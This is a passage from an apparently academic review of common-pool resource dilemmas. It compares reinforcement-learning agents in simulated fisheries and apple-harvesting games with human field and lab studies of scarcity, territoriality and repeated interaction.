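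Danassis and colleagues conclude that larger groups need more stock per agent. Comparing the smallest and largest groups in their table supports this, but the requirement hardly changes between 2 and 16 agents, then rises sharply between 16 and 32. They attribute the difficulty in larger groups to learning, since each agent has to improve its behaviour while many others are changing theirs. An agent in a large group also bears a smaller share of the damage it does.

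Faster regrowth helps large groups. With $r = 2$ and no signal, 64 agents starting at 0.9 times the safe level sustained the lake for all 500 steps, compared with 53 steps at $r = 1$. The safe level is lower when $r = 2$, so these agents also had less stock per head than those at $r = 1$.

At levels of 0.2 and 0.3, every group failed within about five steps, though the lake could have supported them. At 0.2, eight agents could have caught about 200 units over 500 steps by fishing at 14 per cent of maximum effort, but they caught only 1.5. One likely reason is that agents have to experiment before they can learn. If untrained agents choose their efforts evenly between zero and the maximum, they average half the maximum effort, which empties the lake at once at any level below about 0.32. They would then almost never see the stock recover, so they could not learn that fishing less would let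 them catch more over time.

A failure to sustain a scarce resource may reflect the learning algorithm as much as the scarcity. Danassis and colleagues also tried DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), another common method for continuous actions. It never found a sustainable policy, with or without the signal, though this can hardly include lakes above the safe level, where no amount of fishing exhausts the stock. Danassis and colleagues suspect that PPO succeeded because its small policy updates prevent a sudden shift to overfishing. In Caftory and colleagues' apple commons game, however, it was the agents trained with PPO that did not recover from the collapse.

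### Taking turns by a meaningless signal

The signal improved survival most when the stock was moderately scarce. At a level of 0.4, runs with eight agents lasted 491 steps with the signal and 11 without it. The signal also lowered the level needed for full-length runs from 1.0 to 0.7 with 32 agents, and to 0.9 with 64 agents.

The signal worked by letting the agents take turns. In one example with four agents, two fished at the first and third values of the counter, and the other two at the second and fourth. In another, two agents had a counter with three values. They took turns fishing at two of the values and both rested at the third, which gave the fish a fallow period.

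The same pattern appears in larger groups. At 0.5 without the signal, an average of 6.8 of the eight agents fished at moderate effort at each step. With the signal, an average of 3.7 were nearly idle and 3.3 fished at nearly full effort.

Turn-taking also improved catches at levels where the lake survived without it. At level 1.0, 64 agents caught a total of 297 units without the signal and 5,350 with it. The largest sustainable catch would have given them about 8,400. Without the signal, the agents kept the stock so low that even fishing at full effort brought in very little.

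The agents don't need to know how many of them there are. With 32 agents at a level of 0.9, the total catch was 166 units without a signal, 431 with a counter of 16 values, 637 with 32 values and 970 with 48. Danassis and colleagues suggest that counters with more values allow more schedules, including ones with rest periods. This complicates comparisons between groups in the main experiment, where larger groups had counters with more values. At 0.4, eight agents with the signal did far better than four, possibly because their counter had eight values instead of four.

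These schedules look like conventions, as with the boats that go out on alternate days. They cannot be norms, because the agents have no way to see or punish one that fishes out of turn. It isn't clear whether an agent keeps to its schedule because it would gain nothing by breaking it or because it hasn't discovered the gain. Retraining one agent while the others kept to their turns would show which. If it learned to fish all the time, the convention would be fragile wherever agents continue to learn.

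### Fewer jobs for language-model agents

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, varied scarcity among agents that run on language models. Five agents spend energy on all the text they generate, and larger models spend more. They earn energy by answering exam questions, and share the reward if several answer the same question correctly. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another donates some. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own energy in one version and the group's energy in the other.

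Hansen and colleagues cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round and compared the results over 30 rounds, with five runs per condition. The effects were mixed. Under the selfish instruction, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds in both conditions. With fewer jobs, one of the larger models lasted 9 rounds on average instead of 14, while the other lasted 7 instead of 5.

Under the group instruction, two of the small models became more efficient when jobs were scarce. Each earned about 1.3 times the energy it used when there were 6 jobs, but less than it used when there were 12. With fewer jobs, they chose more hard, high-reward questions, answered more of them correctly, and used less energy deciding what to do. A third small model did worse, running out of energy at least once in three of five runs instead of two. Donations fell from 29 to 24 per cent of one agent's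 actions but rose from 9 to 13 per cent of another's.

Agents chose the same job more often when there were fewer jobs. These collisions rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run under the selfish instruction and from 8.6 to 10.0 under the group instruction. Most of these differences are only suggestive, because there were five runs and the results varied widely between them.

Like Gathering, the experiment is limited because new jobs appear every round no matter how many the agents took before, so there is no stock to deplete. It also gave the agents no way to attack one another. Hansen and colleagues tested a sabotage action separately, with the full 12 jobs, and only one agent used it, four times. They did not test whether scarcity would make sabotage more common.

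### Experiments with people

*The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2015) studies the regrowth rate of a shared resource in a repeated game where the current stock depends on past harvests. In the paper's theoretical model, self-interested players preserve the resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough, so there is no dilemma. At lower growth rates, they deplete it.

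In the laboratory, fast regrowth was necessary but not sufficient for managing the resource well. Some groups failed even when regrowth was fast enough that, in the model, self-interested players would preserve the resource. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had measured before the game how willing each person was to follow a costly rule, and they found that success also depended on a group having enough rule-followers. In the 2013 working paper of the same title, they reported that grouping people by this willingness made the resource easier to manage.

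Learners in the fishery simulations start with no attachment to rules, so the outcome must result from the stock, regrowth, group size and learning method. People bring habits and expectations from elsewhere to an experiment, so two groups facing the same regrowth rate can behave differently.

Experiments that vary how much of a resource people have give conflicting results, several of which are described in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013). Osés-Eraso and Viladrich-Grau found that university students extracted less from a common pool when it was scarce, and Rutte and colleagues obtained similar results. But Blanco and colleagues found that Colombian watershed users cooperated less after a severe cut in the supply. Taking less from a smaller pool does not necessarily show restraint. If a lake's fish stock falls to a quarter of its former size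 and a fishing crew halves its catch, the crew's share of the stock doubles.

Prediger and colleagues studied long-term scarcity in people's lives. They worked with 120 livestock herders in southern Namibia, half from an area that produces 400 to 800 kilograms of vegetation per hectare and half from one that produces less than 100. The difference comes mainly from the soil, so the herders' treatment of the land probably didn't cause it. People in the two areas share an ethnicity, a language and a religion, and population density is almost the same.

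In one experiment, each herder in an anonymous pair received 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage. Each could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 dollars of the other's money. They played once, and destroying money brought no material benefit. In the area with poor pasture, 40 per cent of herders destroyed their partner's money, compared with 23.3 per cent in the area with better pasture.

A second experiment measured cooperation by giving herders in groups of three 10 dollars each and letting them decide how much to put into a common fund. Every dollar contributed paid 50 cents to each member, so contributing helped the group but cost the giver. The herders gave 47 per cent of their money where pasture was poor and 45 per cent where it was better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Living with scarcity was associated with more spite but not with less cooperation.

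Spite is common in games of this kind. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, cite a meta-analysis in which people destroyed others' money about 30 per cent of the time when they could. Fear is a major motive. In one game where a player could pay to disable the other, nobody did so when only one player had the option, but the rate of destruction rose to 77.8 per cent when both had it. Fear does not explain all of the destruction, since other experiments found rates of 11 to 15.5 per cent where the victim had no way to strike.

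Fear also mattered in Namibia, but it does not seem to explain the gap between the areas. Among herders who expected their partner to destroy their money, 93 per cent in the poorer area and 69 per cent in the better one destroyed their partner's. Among those who did not expect it, 22 and 7 per cent did so. These percentages imply that about a quarter of the herders in each area expected to be harmed, so those in the poorer area were no more suspicious, but they were more likely to destroy money whatever they expected.

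The evidence is fairly weak. The difference is 24 people against 14 (one-sided p = 0.04), and it comes from comparing only two areas, which may differ in ways that Prediger and colleagues did not measure. The resemblance to Gathering is also weaker than it appears, because an agent there fires to collect more apples, whereas the herders paid to make someone else poorer.

### A straight line or a hump

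Scholars disagree about whether scarcity encourages or discourages restraint. Prediger and colleagues cite Ostrom's argument that people need to experience scarcity before they develop ways to cooperate, since a plentiful resource gives them little reason to. Others expect scarcity to set off a race for the resource that exhausts it faster. Both could be right at different levels of scarcity. Restraint might be pointless when the resource is plentiful, worthwhile under moderate scarcity and hopeless under extreme scarcity, in which case it would first rise and then fall as scarcity increased.

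The fishery simulations are the best available test because they cover eleven levels of scarcity. Danassis and colleagues measured how strongly each agent's effort depended on the signal, which indicates how much the group relied on turn-taking. With eight agents, this dependence was 0.04 at levels of 0.2 and 0.3, jumped to 1.01 at 0.4, and then declined unevenly to 0.10 at 1.2.

Norm acquisition peaks at an intermediate level of scarcity. It falls sharply when the resource is scarcer and gradually when it is more plentiful. The gradual decline fits the incentives, because the group gains less from holding back as stock per head rises, and gains nothing at about 1.5 times the safe level. The sharp drop has more to do with learning. At 0.2, the lake could have sustained the agents, but they emptied it before they could learn this.

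For this reason, the scarce side of the hump may not apply to people. Fishers who already know that fish need time to breed would not have to empty a lake to learn it. Extreme scarcity could still lead them to overfish if they have to eat today. Prediger and colleagues limit their finding on cooperation to scarcity above the level of bare survival, and cite Turnbull's account of how mutual help broke down among the Ik people of Uganda during a severe famine. The Namibian herders were probably well above bare survival, since the median herd in the poorer area was equivalent to 60 goats or sheep and a viable flock is usually estimated at 30 to 35.

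The conflicting results of the extraction experiments would fit a hump-shaped relationship if the students faced moderate scarcity and the Colombian watershed users faced more severe scarcity. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and distinguishing a hump from a straight line requires testing at least three levels of scarcity on similar people in the same game.

As a resource dwindles, conflict within a group may rise steadily, while restraint first increases and then collapses. In Gathering, aggression was low when resources were plentiful and high when they were scarce, with no sign of a decline at the scarce end.

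The position of any hump also depends on the number of agents harvesting. In the fishery without a signal, a stock level of 0.8 was comfortable for 16 agents but ruinous for 64, even though the amount of fish per agent was the same.

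## Local regrowth, territory and limited contact

In the simulated fishery, all agents drew on a single stock, so a large catch by one hurt everyone. In many other commons, the damage from overharvesting stays close to where it happens. This locality can mean three different things, and each changes who is harmed.

A resource's growth may depend on the stock nearby. In the commons game, apples grow back only if others survive within two squares, so an agent that strips a patch hurts whoever would have harvested there later. The patch stays bare however many apples grow on the rest of the map, whereas an overfished bay can be repopulated by fish from elsewhere.

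Agents may be able to defend part of the resource. An agent that keeps others out of a patch collects all of the patch's later growth and bears the whole loss if it takes too much.

If contact is limited to neighbours, each agent shares the resource with only a few others, and together they bear the loss from overuse. These neighbourhoods usually overlap, so damage in one can spread to the next.

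As on the lake, let $D$ be the later harvest that the group loses when an agent eats an apple now, and let $f$ be the fraction of it that this agent would have collected. A selfish agent gains by leaving the apple only if

$$fD > 1$$

Local regrowth can raise $f$ from 1/7, when seven agents use a patch equally, to 1, when a patch has a sole owner. An agent still gains nothing by sparing an apple that a rival is about to eat, so local regrowth does little to encourage restraint when every agent can reach every patch.

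### One agent with a beam

Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn to create its own territory. They put twelve agents on the large open map and let only one use the tagging beam. This agent learned to stay in a small part of the map and tag the others when they came near. In one typical episode, it held the lower left corner.

The tagger generally kept its territory well stocked with apples and collected more than the other agents. The other eleven shared most of the map and generally exhausted its apples. All twelve had the same learning method and sought the same reward, so the difference came from the tagger's beam, which let it keep the apples that later grew in its patch.

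The tagger probably learned some restraint, since Perolat and colleagues had already found that a lone agent learns to harvest sustainably on a small map. The healthy stock alone does not prove this, because keeping eleven competitors away reduces harvesting on a patch even if the owner picks as fast as it can.

### Walled maps and inequality

In a second experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the beam and varied how easily the agents could keep one another out. They built four maps, three with regions enclosed by walls. To see whether early success lasted, they found the agent that earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes and followed its rewards through the rest of training.

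| Entrances to each region | Apples | Early leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One | Same layout in every region | Temporary |
| One | Denser in one region | Lasting |
| Three | Same layout in every region | None |
| No interior walls | Same layout in every region | None |

Rewards were less equal on the maps where exclusion was easier. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. Other agents eventually caught up when the regions were equally productive, presumably by learning to hold regions of their own, but they never caught up when one region was richer than the rest.

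Catching up doesn't make everyone equal, because with twelve agents and four regions, having one owner per region would leave eight agents without a region. If the four owners split the whole harvest evenly, the equality score would be only 0.33.

Perolat and colleagues conclude that sustainable harvesting emerges more readily in private zones than elsewhere. Their evidence is the experiment with one tagger. For the four maps, they report how equal the rewards were but not how long the apples lasted. These results therefore show that walls produce inequality, but not whether they protect the stock.

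### Open, closed and partnership layouts

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of games for testing groups of learning agents, includes three versions of the commons game, called Commons Harvest. The versions differ mainly in how many agents it takes to defend the apples.

- Open has no interior walls. Any agent can reach any patch, so preserving a patch requires restraint from everyone.
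- Closed has rooms full of apples, each with a single entrance that one agent can guard. Agapiou and colleagues describe this as turning a hard group problem into several easier problems for one agent.
- Partnership has rooms with two entrances, so it takes two agents to guard one. Each has to rely on the other to defend its entrance and not to overharvest the apples they share.

An intruder hit by a guard's beam returns to the game outside the room in Partnership, and has to get past the guards again.

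Apples also grow back more slowly than in the original game. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. If agents harvested a plus-shaped patch of five positions down to one apple, a second would take about 250 steps on average to grow, compared with 25 under the original rule.

Agents could also protect a room by taking turns harvesting instead of excluding others. This would spread the apples more evenly, but Agapiou and colleagues have never seen agents learn it by themselves. Their benchmark wouldn't reward more even sharing either, since it scores agents by their average return.

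### Walls and selfish learners

Guo and colleagues trained seven PPO agents on each layout in SocialJax. They also varied how much the agents shared their rewards. Each agent kept a proportion $s$ of its own reward and divided the rest equally among the other six. The sharing ratio is the value an agent gets from a co-player's apple, divided by the value it gets from one of its own:

$$\rho = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)s}$$

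Agents receive only their own rewards at a ratio of 0, and an equal share of the total (the common reward) at a ratio of 1. With seven agents and a ratio of 0.25, each agent keeps 40 per cent of its reward and gives 10 per cent to each of the others.

| Layout | Individual reward | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
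| Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

Walls alone did not stop agents with individual rewards from depleting the apples. These agents did about equally badly on all three layouts and left fewer than two apples on the map on average, compared with 18 to 24 under common reward.

However, walls reduced the amount of sharing agents needed before they showed restraint. At a ratio of 0.25, agents on the open map did hardly better than selfish ones. Those on the closed map reached 57 per cent of the return they earned under common reward, and those on the partnership map reached 40 per cent. Agents needed the least sharing on the closed map, where one agent can guard a room.

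A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If an agent values a co-player's apple at $\rho$ of one of its own, it gains by sparing an apple when

$$D\left[f + \rho(1-f)\right] > 1$$

The left-hand side is the value to the agent of the later growth, including the part that goes to others. The values below are for an apple worth 2.5 later apples, an invented figure, when all seven agents use the patch and when walls limit it to three agents.

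| Sharing ratio | Seven agents use the patch | Three agents use the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.67 |

Without sharing, an agent does better by eating the apple, whether or not there are walls. At a sharing ratio of 0.25, it does better by sparing the apple only with walls, and at 0.5 it does better by sparing it with or without them. In this example, walls and sharing partly substitute for each other, because both make an agent take more of the loss into account.

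Guo and colleagues summarise their results by the smallest ratio that gives at least 95 per cent of the best return. This ratio is 0.75 on the two walled maps and 1 on the open map. But the open map reached 94 per cent at 0.75, so that difference is within the noise. The gap at 0.25 is much larger than the variation between runs and is better evidence that walls matter.

Willis and colleagues found a similar threshold on an open map. They started with seven agents that had already learned to strip the map of apples, then increased the sharing in steps. At a ratio of 0.33, the group collected 295 apples on average, with large differences between runs. At 0.4, it collected 540 and the differences were small. On Guo and colleagues' open map, the outcome likewise changed from collapse to a good harvest somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5.

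Walls seemed to matter less under a second method that Guo and colleagues tried, which penalised each agent for missing a target for how much the others should earn relative to itself. When the target was equal earnings, returns were 68 on the open map, 75 on the closed map and 72 on the partnership map. When the target was for the others to earn about 2.4 times as much as the agent, returns rose to 238, 299 and 226. Returns improved between the same two settings on all three maps, so walls did not visibly lower the threshold. But agents that have all stripped the map together already earn roughly equal amounts, so the equal-earnings target gave them no reason to hold back on any layout.

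It's unclear why selfish agents did not learn to guard the rooms, when some of Perolat and colleagues' agents did so on walled maps. Guarding is worthwhile only if there are apples left to guard, so an agent may have to learn defence and restraint at about the same time. PPO and the slower regrowth may also have made guarding harder to learn. The main reason is probably not that all seven agents shared one neural network in Guo and colleagues' main runs, although this would make it difficult for one agent to become an owner before the rest, because agents with separate networks had almost identical learning curves.

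### Why one defector ruins the open map

Guo and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams for the three layouts. They treated agents trained under common reward as cooperators and agents trained under individual reward as defectors, mixed the two in different proportions, and averaged their returns over 30 episodes.

On the open map, a single defector greatly reduced the other agents' returns. Defectors typically eat the last apple in a patch, and one agent can do this to patch after patch because it can walk freely between them. Six cooperators cannot make up for this by holding back, because their restraint leaves more apples for the defector, and they tend to hold back even more when one is present.

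On the closed map, only multiple defectors could do severe damage, because a lone defector that had stripped one room still had to find and get through the entrance to the other. The walls limited the damage even when no owner was at the entrance.

In all three diagrams, an agent earned more by defecting if some of the others defected, but more by cooperating if all the others cooperated. In the terms of the earlier fishing example, the agents faced fear but not greed. Mutual restraint would then be stable without punishment once the group reached it, because a defector among cooperators also suffers from the ruined patches.

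The diagrams probably make restraint look more stable than it is, because they compare only two policies. A selfish agent might do better with a policy in between, such as taking a little more than its share while leaving the last apple. Willis and colleagues' agents learned to harvest sustainably in small groups, but their restraint broke down when the group grew to five.

### Pools shared with neighbours

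In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, 50 individuals have an average of four neighbours each. Every individual is at the centre of a pool that it shares with its neighbours, and also belongs to each of their pools. Cooperators put resources into all the pools they belong to, and defectors put in nothing. The contents of each pool grow by half, up to a limit, and an allocation rule divides them among its members.

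Individuals in this population learn by imitation, not reinforcement. Each one picks a random neighbour and may copy its choice to cooperate or defect. The probability of copying rises with how much more the neighbour gained in the last round, and is 88 per cent when the difference is 2 units. Individuals also use up resources at every step, and those with too little left cannot cooperate.

Equal allocation, one of two simple rules the study compared, gives every member of a pool the same amount. It drove cooperation and resources to almost zero. A unit placed in a pool of five grows to 1.5 units, but the contributor gets back only 0.3, and would get back only 0.75 in a pool of two. Limiting contact to a few neighbours therefore doesn't make contributing worthwhile by itself.

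Proportional allocation divides each pool in proportion to what each member contributes, so a contributor gets back 1.5 units for each unit put in. Defectors get nothing, and once their resources run down they can never cooperate again. About half the population ended up cooperating, and inequality was high, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65.

A reinforcement-learning planner did better. It decided how to divide every pool, and its reward was the population's average resources. On networks where a few individuals have many neighbours, cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent over 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. But in eight training runs without guidance, cooperation averaged 5 per cent. When the planner could imitate three hand-written rules early in training, cooperation exceeded 90 per cent in seven of eight runs.

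The researchers then approximated the planner's decisions with a simpler rule that depends on the resources around a pool and its centre's number of neighbours:

- Where the centre has few neighbours, it sometimes keeps a larger part of its own pool.
- Where it has a moderate number, members receive mostly in proportion to what they contributed, with some equal sharing when resources are low.
- Where it has many, members share more equally when resources are plentiful.

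On new networks and over 20,000 steps, the planner's results got worse on two of the four network types, while the simpler rule kept cooperation high on all four. Its Gini coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.28, about what equal allocation would give if everyone cooperated.

The study shows that the same local contacts can lead to collapse or to near-universal cooperation, depending on how the group's resources are divided. It does not show whether fewer contacts help, because the average number of neighbours was always four. Its individuals also choose whether to contribute to a pool, not how much to harvest from one. The planner imposes the allocation rule from outside, so it is not a norm that the individuals themselves uphold.

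### Territories among people

People have created territories in a laboratory game much like the apple commons. In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) let participants harvest a renewable resource spread over a virtual landscape in real time. Anyone could harvest anywhere in all three rounds. Without communication, participants quickly exhausted the resource. When they could talk face to face between rounds, they agreed to divide up the space and harvest more slowly.

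Some participants had already taken part in a similar experiment with private property. They were more effective at making rules, but tended to copy the property system they knew. Newcomers needed an extra round to reach the same level of resource use, and invented a wider variety of rules.

These participants agreed on a boundary before anyone had to fight for it, which the simulated agents could not do. Their agreements also covered the rate of harvesting. Because they adopted both measures together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from dividing the space.

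In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) let participants pay to change from open access to private property, and half did. Groups that had experienced private property earned more after open access returned, but their members' earnings were less equal. Perolat and colleagues' walled maps also produced inequality, although there the agents had to take and hold their regions by force.

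Lobster fishers in Maine have defended informal territories for over a century. Acheson and Gardner (2005), in *Spatial Strategies and Territoriality in the Maine Lobster Industry*, used game theory to explain three stages in how these territories developed. In their model, players choose whether to defend their own boundaries or invade someone else's. Each stage is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing its strategy alone.

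Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, describe how the territories work. A territory can enclose lobsters fairly easily, since an adult usually stays within 32 kilometres over a year. Fishers need a state licence and acceptance by a "harbour gang", a group of about 8 to 50 boats. A gang's territory is typically smaller than 100 square miles. Members first warn intruders, then damage their traps or cut them loose. The sabotage is illegal, and victims often retaliate.

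Whether a gang defends or invades an area depends on how valuable the fishing is, how easily the gang can watch over it and how much it costs to get there. Most mainland gangs defend the water near their harbour fiercely and care less about areas further out. Island gangs tend to defend their whole territory up to a precise line. Similarly, agents in the simulated maps could hold a region with one entrance more easily than one with three.

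### Private property or a norm?

One objection is that none of this amounts to a norm for managing a commons. An agent that keeps others out of a patch turns it into private property and so has a selfish reason to look after it, while the agents it excludes must compete for what remains. Perolat and colleagues' lone tagger fits this description. No group upheld its boundary, and the other eleven agents continued to exhaust the rest of the map.

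The partnership layout comes closer to a shared territory, because two agents have to guard it together, but they may still avoid sharing it. For some tests, Agapiou and colleagues trained agents to be good partners by heavily penalising them for crossing the middle of the room. Each agent learned to guard one entrance and harvest only on its own side. The agents shared the work of defence, but each in effect had a private half, with a boundary set by the experimenters.

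However, many human communities enforce boundaries together. In Maine, individuals and families once fished the water next to their own land. According to Waring and Acheson, this became unworkable as lobstering spread, and fishers began to defend larger areas together. The whole group benefits when someone drives off an intruder, but the defenders risk losing their traps, being prosecuted and getting injured. Older, respected members often leave the dangerous work to younger ones. A selfish member would do better to let others take these risks, so defending the territory is itself a social dilemma.

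The boundaries therefore meet the definition of a norm, because fishers can physically enter other gangs' grounds but are expected not to, and the gang punishes those who do. The boundaries also depend on force. Around 1960, fishers from upper Muscongus Bay began setting traps at the mouth of the bay, where fishers from two other harbours worked. After years of trap cutting, they won enough ground to turn it into a mixed fishing area.

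The norm against intruders gave a gang's members a reason to conserve lobsters, but they still had to agree on limits for themselves, because they shared the territory as a commons. From the 1950s, members of most gangs competed by setting more and more traps. Four islands introduced effective limits in their own territories in the 1970s, but fishers on most of the coast had to wait for a 1995 state law, which created seven zones with elected councils and professional wardens.

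## Repeated interaction and the length of the future

Lobster fishers in a Maine harbour gang work beside the same people in the same water for decades. A lobster left in the sea may still be there next year, and a neighbour who took too many may still be fishing nearby. Simulated agents also play many rounds, but "many rounds" can mean four different things, and only some of them give an agent a reason to limit its harvest.

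### Four kinds of repetition

An episode usually lasts many steps, and an agent's return includes the rewards from all later steps. An agent can therefore gain by leaving an apple now and picking the new growth later. How much it should leave depends on the discount factor. On the lake described earlier, where a stock of $x$ tonnes grows by $0.4x(1 - x/1000)$ tonnes a year, a sole owner who leaves one more tonne can land an extra $1 + 0.4(1 - x/500)$ tonnes next year. The owner gains by waiting as long as that amount, multiplied by the discount factor, is above 1.

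| Discount factor per year | Stock a sole owner keeps (tonnes) | Lasting catch per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 487 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 361 | 92 |
| 0.8 | 188 | 61 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

A boat that shares the lake has less reason to wait, because the others may land the tonne it leaves.

Training also repeats the whole episode thousands of times. This gives agents practice but no incentive to cooperate, because an agent's return normally includes only rewards from the current episode. If one agent spares another in episode 900 and the other repays it in episode 901, the learning rule does not connect the two.

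Meeting the same partner again can make restraint worthwhile, but only if an agent can tell what its partner did before and respond to it. Without that information, an agent is in the same position as one that meets a stranger every time.

Finally, the resource may never reset, so that damage lasts. At the usual discount factor of 0.99, an agent halfway through a 1,000-step episode gives almost no weight to rewards after the reset, so it would behave much the same without one. The reset matters more in the last hundred steps, when an agent would gain by harvesting everything left. But the agents in Gathering, the two-player apple game of Leibo and colleagues, see only an image of the squares around them, with no count of steps, so they cannot time a last-minute harvest. Resets probably matter more for learning than for incentives, since they give agents thousands of fresh stocks to experiment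 on.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Game theory has a standard condition for cooperation between two players who keep meeting. Suppose they play the Prisoner's Dilemma without end, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who always cooperates earns $R$ in every round, which is worth

$$R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\gamma}$$

A player who defects earns $T$ once and $P$ in every later round, worth $T + \gamma P/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation is at least as good if

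$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \ge T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$ and collecting the terms in $\gamma$ gives

$$\gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

The discount factor must be at least $(T-R)/(T-P)$. The numerator is what a player gains by defecting once, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls when the other player retaliates. With $T=4$, $R=3$ and $P=1$, the minimum is 1/3.

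| Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 0.33 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 13 |

The same reasoning applies to larger groups if everyone reacts to a single defection. In the earlier example of five boats, each earns 10 if all hold back and 5 if all overfish, while a lone overfisher earns 13, so the threshold is $3/8$, or 0.375.

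These thresholds are low. Most learning agents in this literature have discount factors far above them, yet many still fail to cooperate.

### Why a learner may miss it

The condition specifies when cooperation is stable, but not whether agents will learn to cooperate. Permanent mutual defection is also stable at every discount factor, which is why the threat of it is credible.

An agent needs some memory to retaliate. Leibo and colleagues' agents act only on what they currently observe, so they can react to a rival that is aiming at them but cannot retaliate for something that happened 50 steps ago and left no trace on the screen.

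Early training also pushes agents toward defection. At first, a partner acts at random, cooperating half the time whatever the agent does. Against such a partner, cooperating earns 1.5 per round on average and defecting earns 2.5, so the agent learns to defect, and its partner does the same. Once both defect, an agent that tries cooperating earns 0 instead of 1, and gains nothing from this unless the partner happens to try cooperating too and both learn that this earns more.

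Exploration can break up cooperation that agents have already learned. If each of two agents acts at random a tenth of the time, and half of those random actions are defections, the chance that 20 rounds pass without an accidental defection is about 13 per cent. If both agents answered any defection by defecting forever, they would soon be locked in mutual defection. A more forgiving strategy would survive such accidents, but the agents would also have to learn to forgive.

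In *Collective Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Sustainability Economics*, Barfuss (2025) reports that agents whose choices depend on the previous round can learn to cooperate, but can also go through long, unpredictable oscillations. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparisons between learning with and without random variation have found that randomness can help agents learn to cooperate.

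Retaliation is harder to target in a commons than in the two-player game. When the stock falls, a fisher may not know who caused it, and retaliating by overfishing hurts the fishers who showed restraint as much as the one responsible.

### Patient agents were more aggressive in Gathering

Leibo and colleagues found that in Gathering, agents with higher discount factors, which give more weight to later rewards, fired at their rival more often, except when apples were so plentiful that no agent had a reason to fire. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a long view of the future favours cooperation.

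Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because aggression delays reward. Firing takes time that an agent could spend collecting apples, and the agent benefits only later, when the rival is out of the game. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent gives up one apple now to chase and hit a rival, and gains three extra apples about 20 steps later. Those three apples are worth about 2.5 apples now at a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the attack worthwhile, but less than 0.4 at a discount factor of 0.9.

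The result also held in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are near it when it is caught. Patient wolves hunted alone more often than impatient ones. Leibo and colleagues explain the effect only for Gathering, so the reason for it in Wolfpack is less clear.

In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, larger networks led to more cooperation. Gathering agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were less aggressive, apparently because they learned to dodge.

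In Gathering, the apples cannot run out, so a patient agent has no supply to protect. The agents also forget what happened earlier, so they cannot keep a truce by threatening to retaliate. The result therefore doesn't contradict the repeated-game condition, but it shows that a higher discount factor does not always produce restraint.

### Caring for the future when the resource can collapse

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) studies a case where patience does lead to cooperation. The game has two states, prosperous and degraded. In the prosperous state, each agent either cooperates by contributing to the group or defects by contributing nothing. The game multiplies the total contribution by a fixed factor and divides the result equally among all agents, including defectors.

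Defection can also make the environment collapse. The probability of collapse at each step is proportional to the fraction of agents that defect, and is $q_c$ if they all do. After a collapse, every agent receives a low payoff $m$ at each step until the environment recovers, which happens with probability $p$ per step whatever the agents do.

Agents base their choices only on the current state of the environment. They do not remember what anyone did, so they cannot retaliate or build trust. If they cooperate, it is because defecting would put their own future at risk.

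Barfuss, in the lecture notes *Dynamic Interactions*, works through the case of two agents. The cost of cooperating is 5 and contributions grow by a factor of 1.2, so while the environment is prosperous the payoffs are $R=1$, $T=3$, $S=-2$ and $P=0$, a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let $q = q_c/2$ be the probability of collapse that one defector adds. Rearranging Barfuss's formula, an agent whose partner cooperates has no reason to defect if

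$$(1-q)(T-R) \le q\,(R-m)\,\frac{1+\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

The left-hand side is the gain from one defection, counted only if the environment survives it. The right-hand side is the probability of causing a collapse, times the loss per step, times the number of steps the loss lasts, with later steps discounted. Raising the discount factor increases only the right-hand side.

An agent whose partner defects has no reason to defect as well if

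$$(1-q)(P-S) \le q\,(P-m)\,\frac{1+\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p-2q)}$$

This condition is harder to satisfy because the partner will probably cause a collapse anyway. One agent's restraint delays the collapse only a little, and the extra time is worth less because the partner isn't contributing.

Barfuss applies the model to global sustainability, with one step per year. If both agents defect, the environment lasts 50 years on average, and recovery takes 10,000 years. The two conditions then give these thresholds:

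| Payoff per year after a collapse | Cooperating pays if the partner cooperates, at a discount factor of at least | Cooperating pays even if the partner defects, at a discount factor of at least |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.985 | never |
| −4 | 0.975 | 0.9999 |
| −6 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
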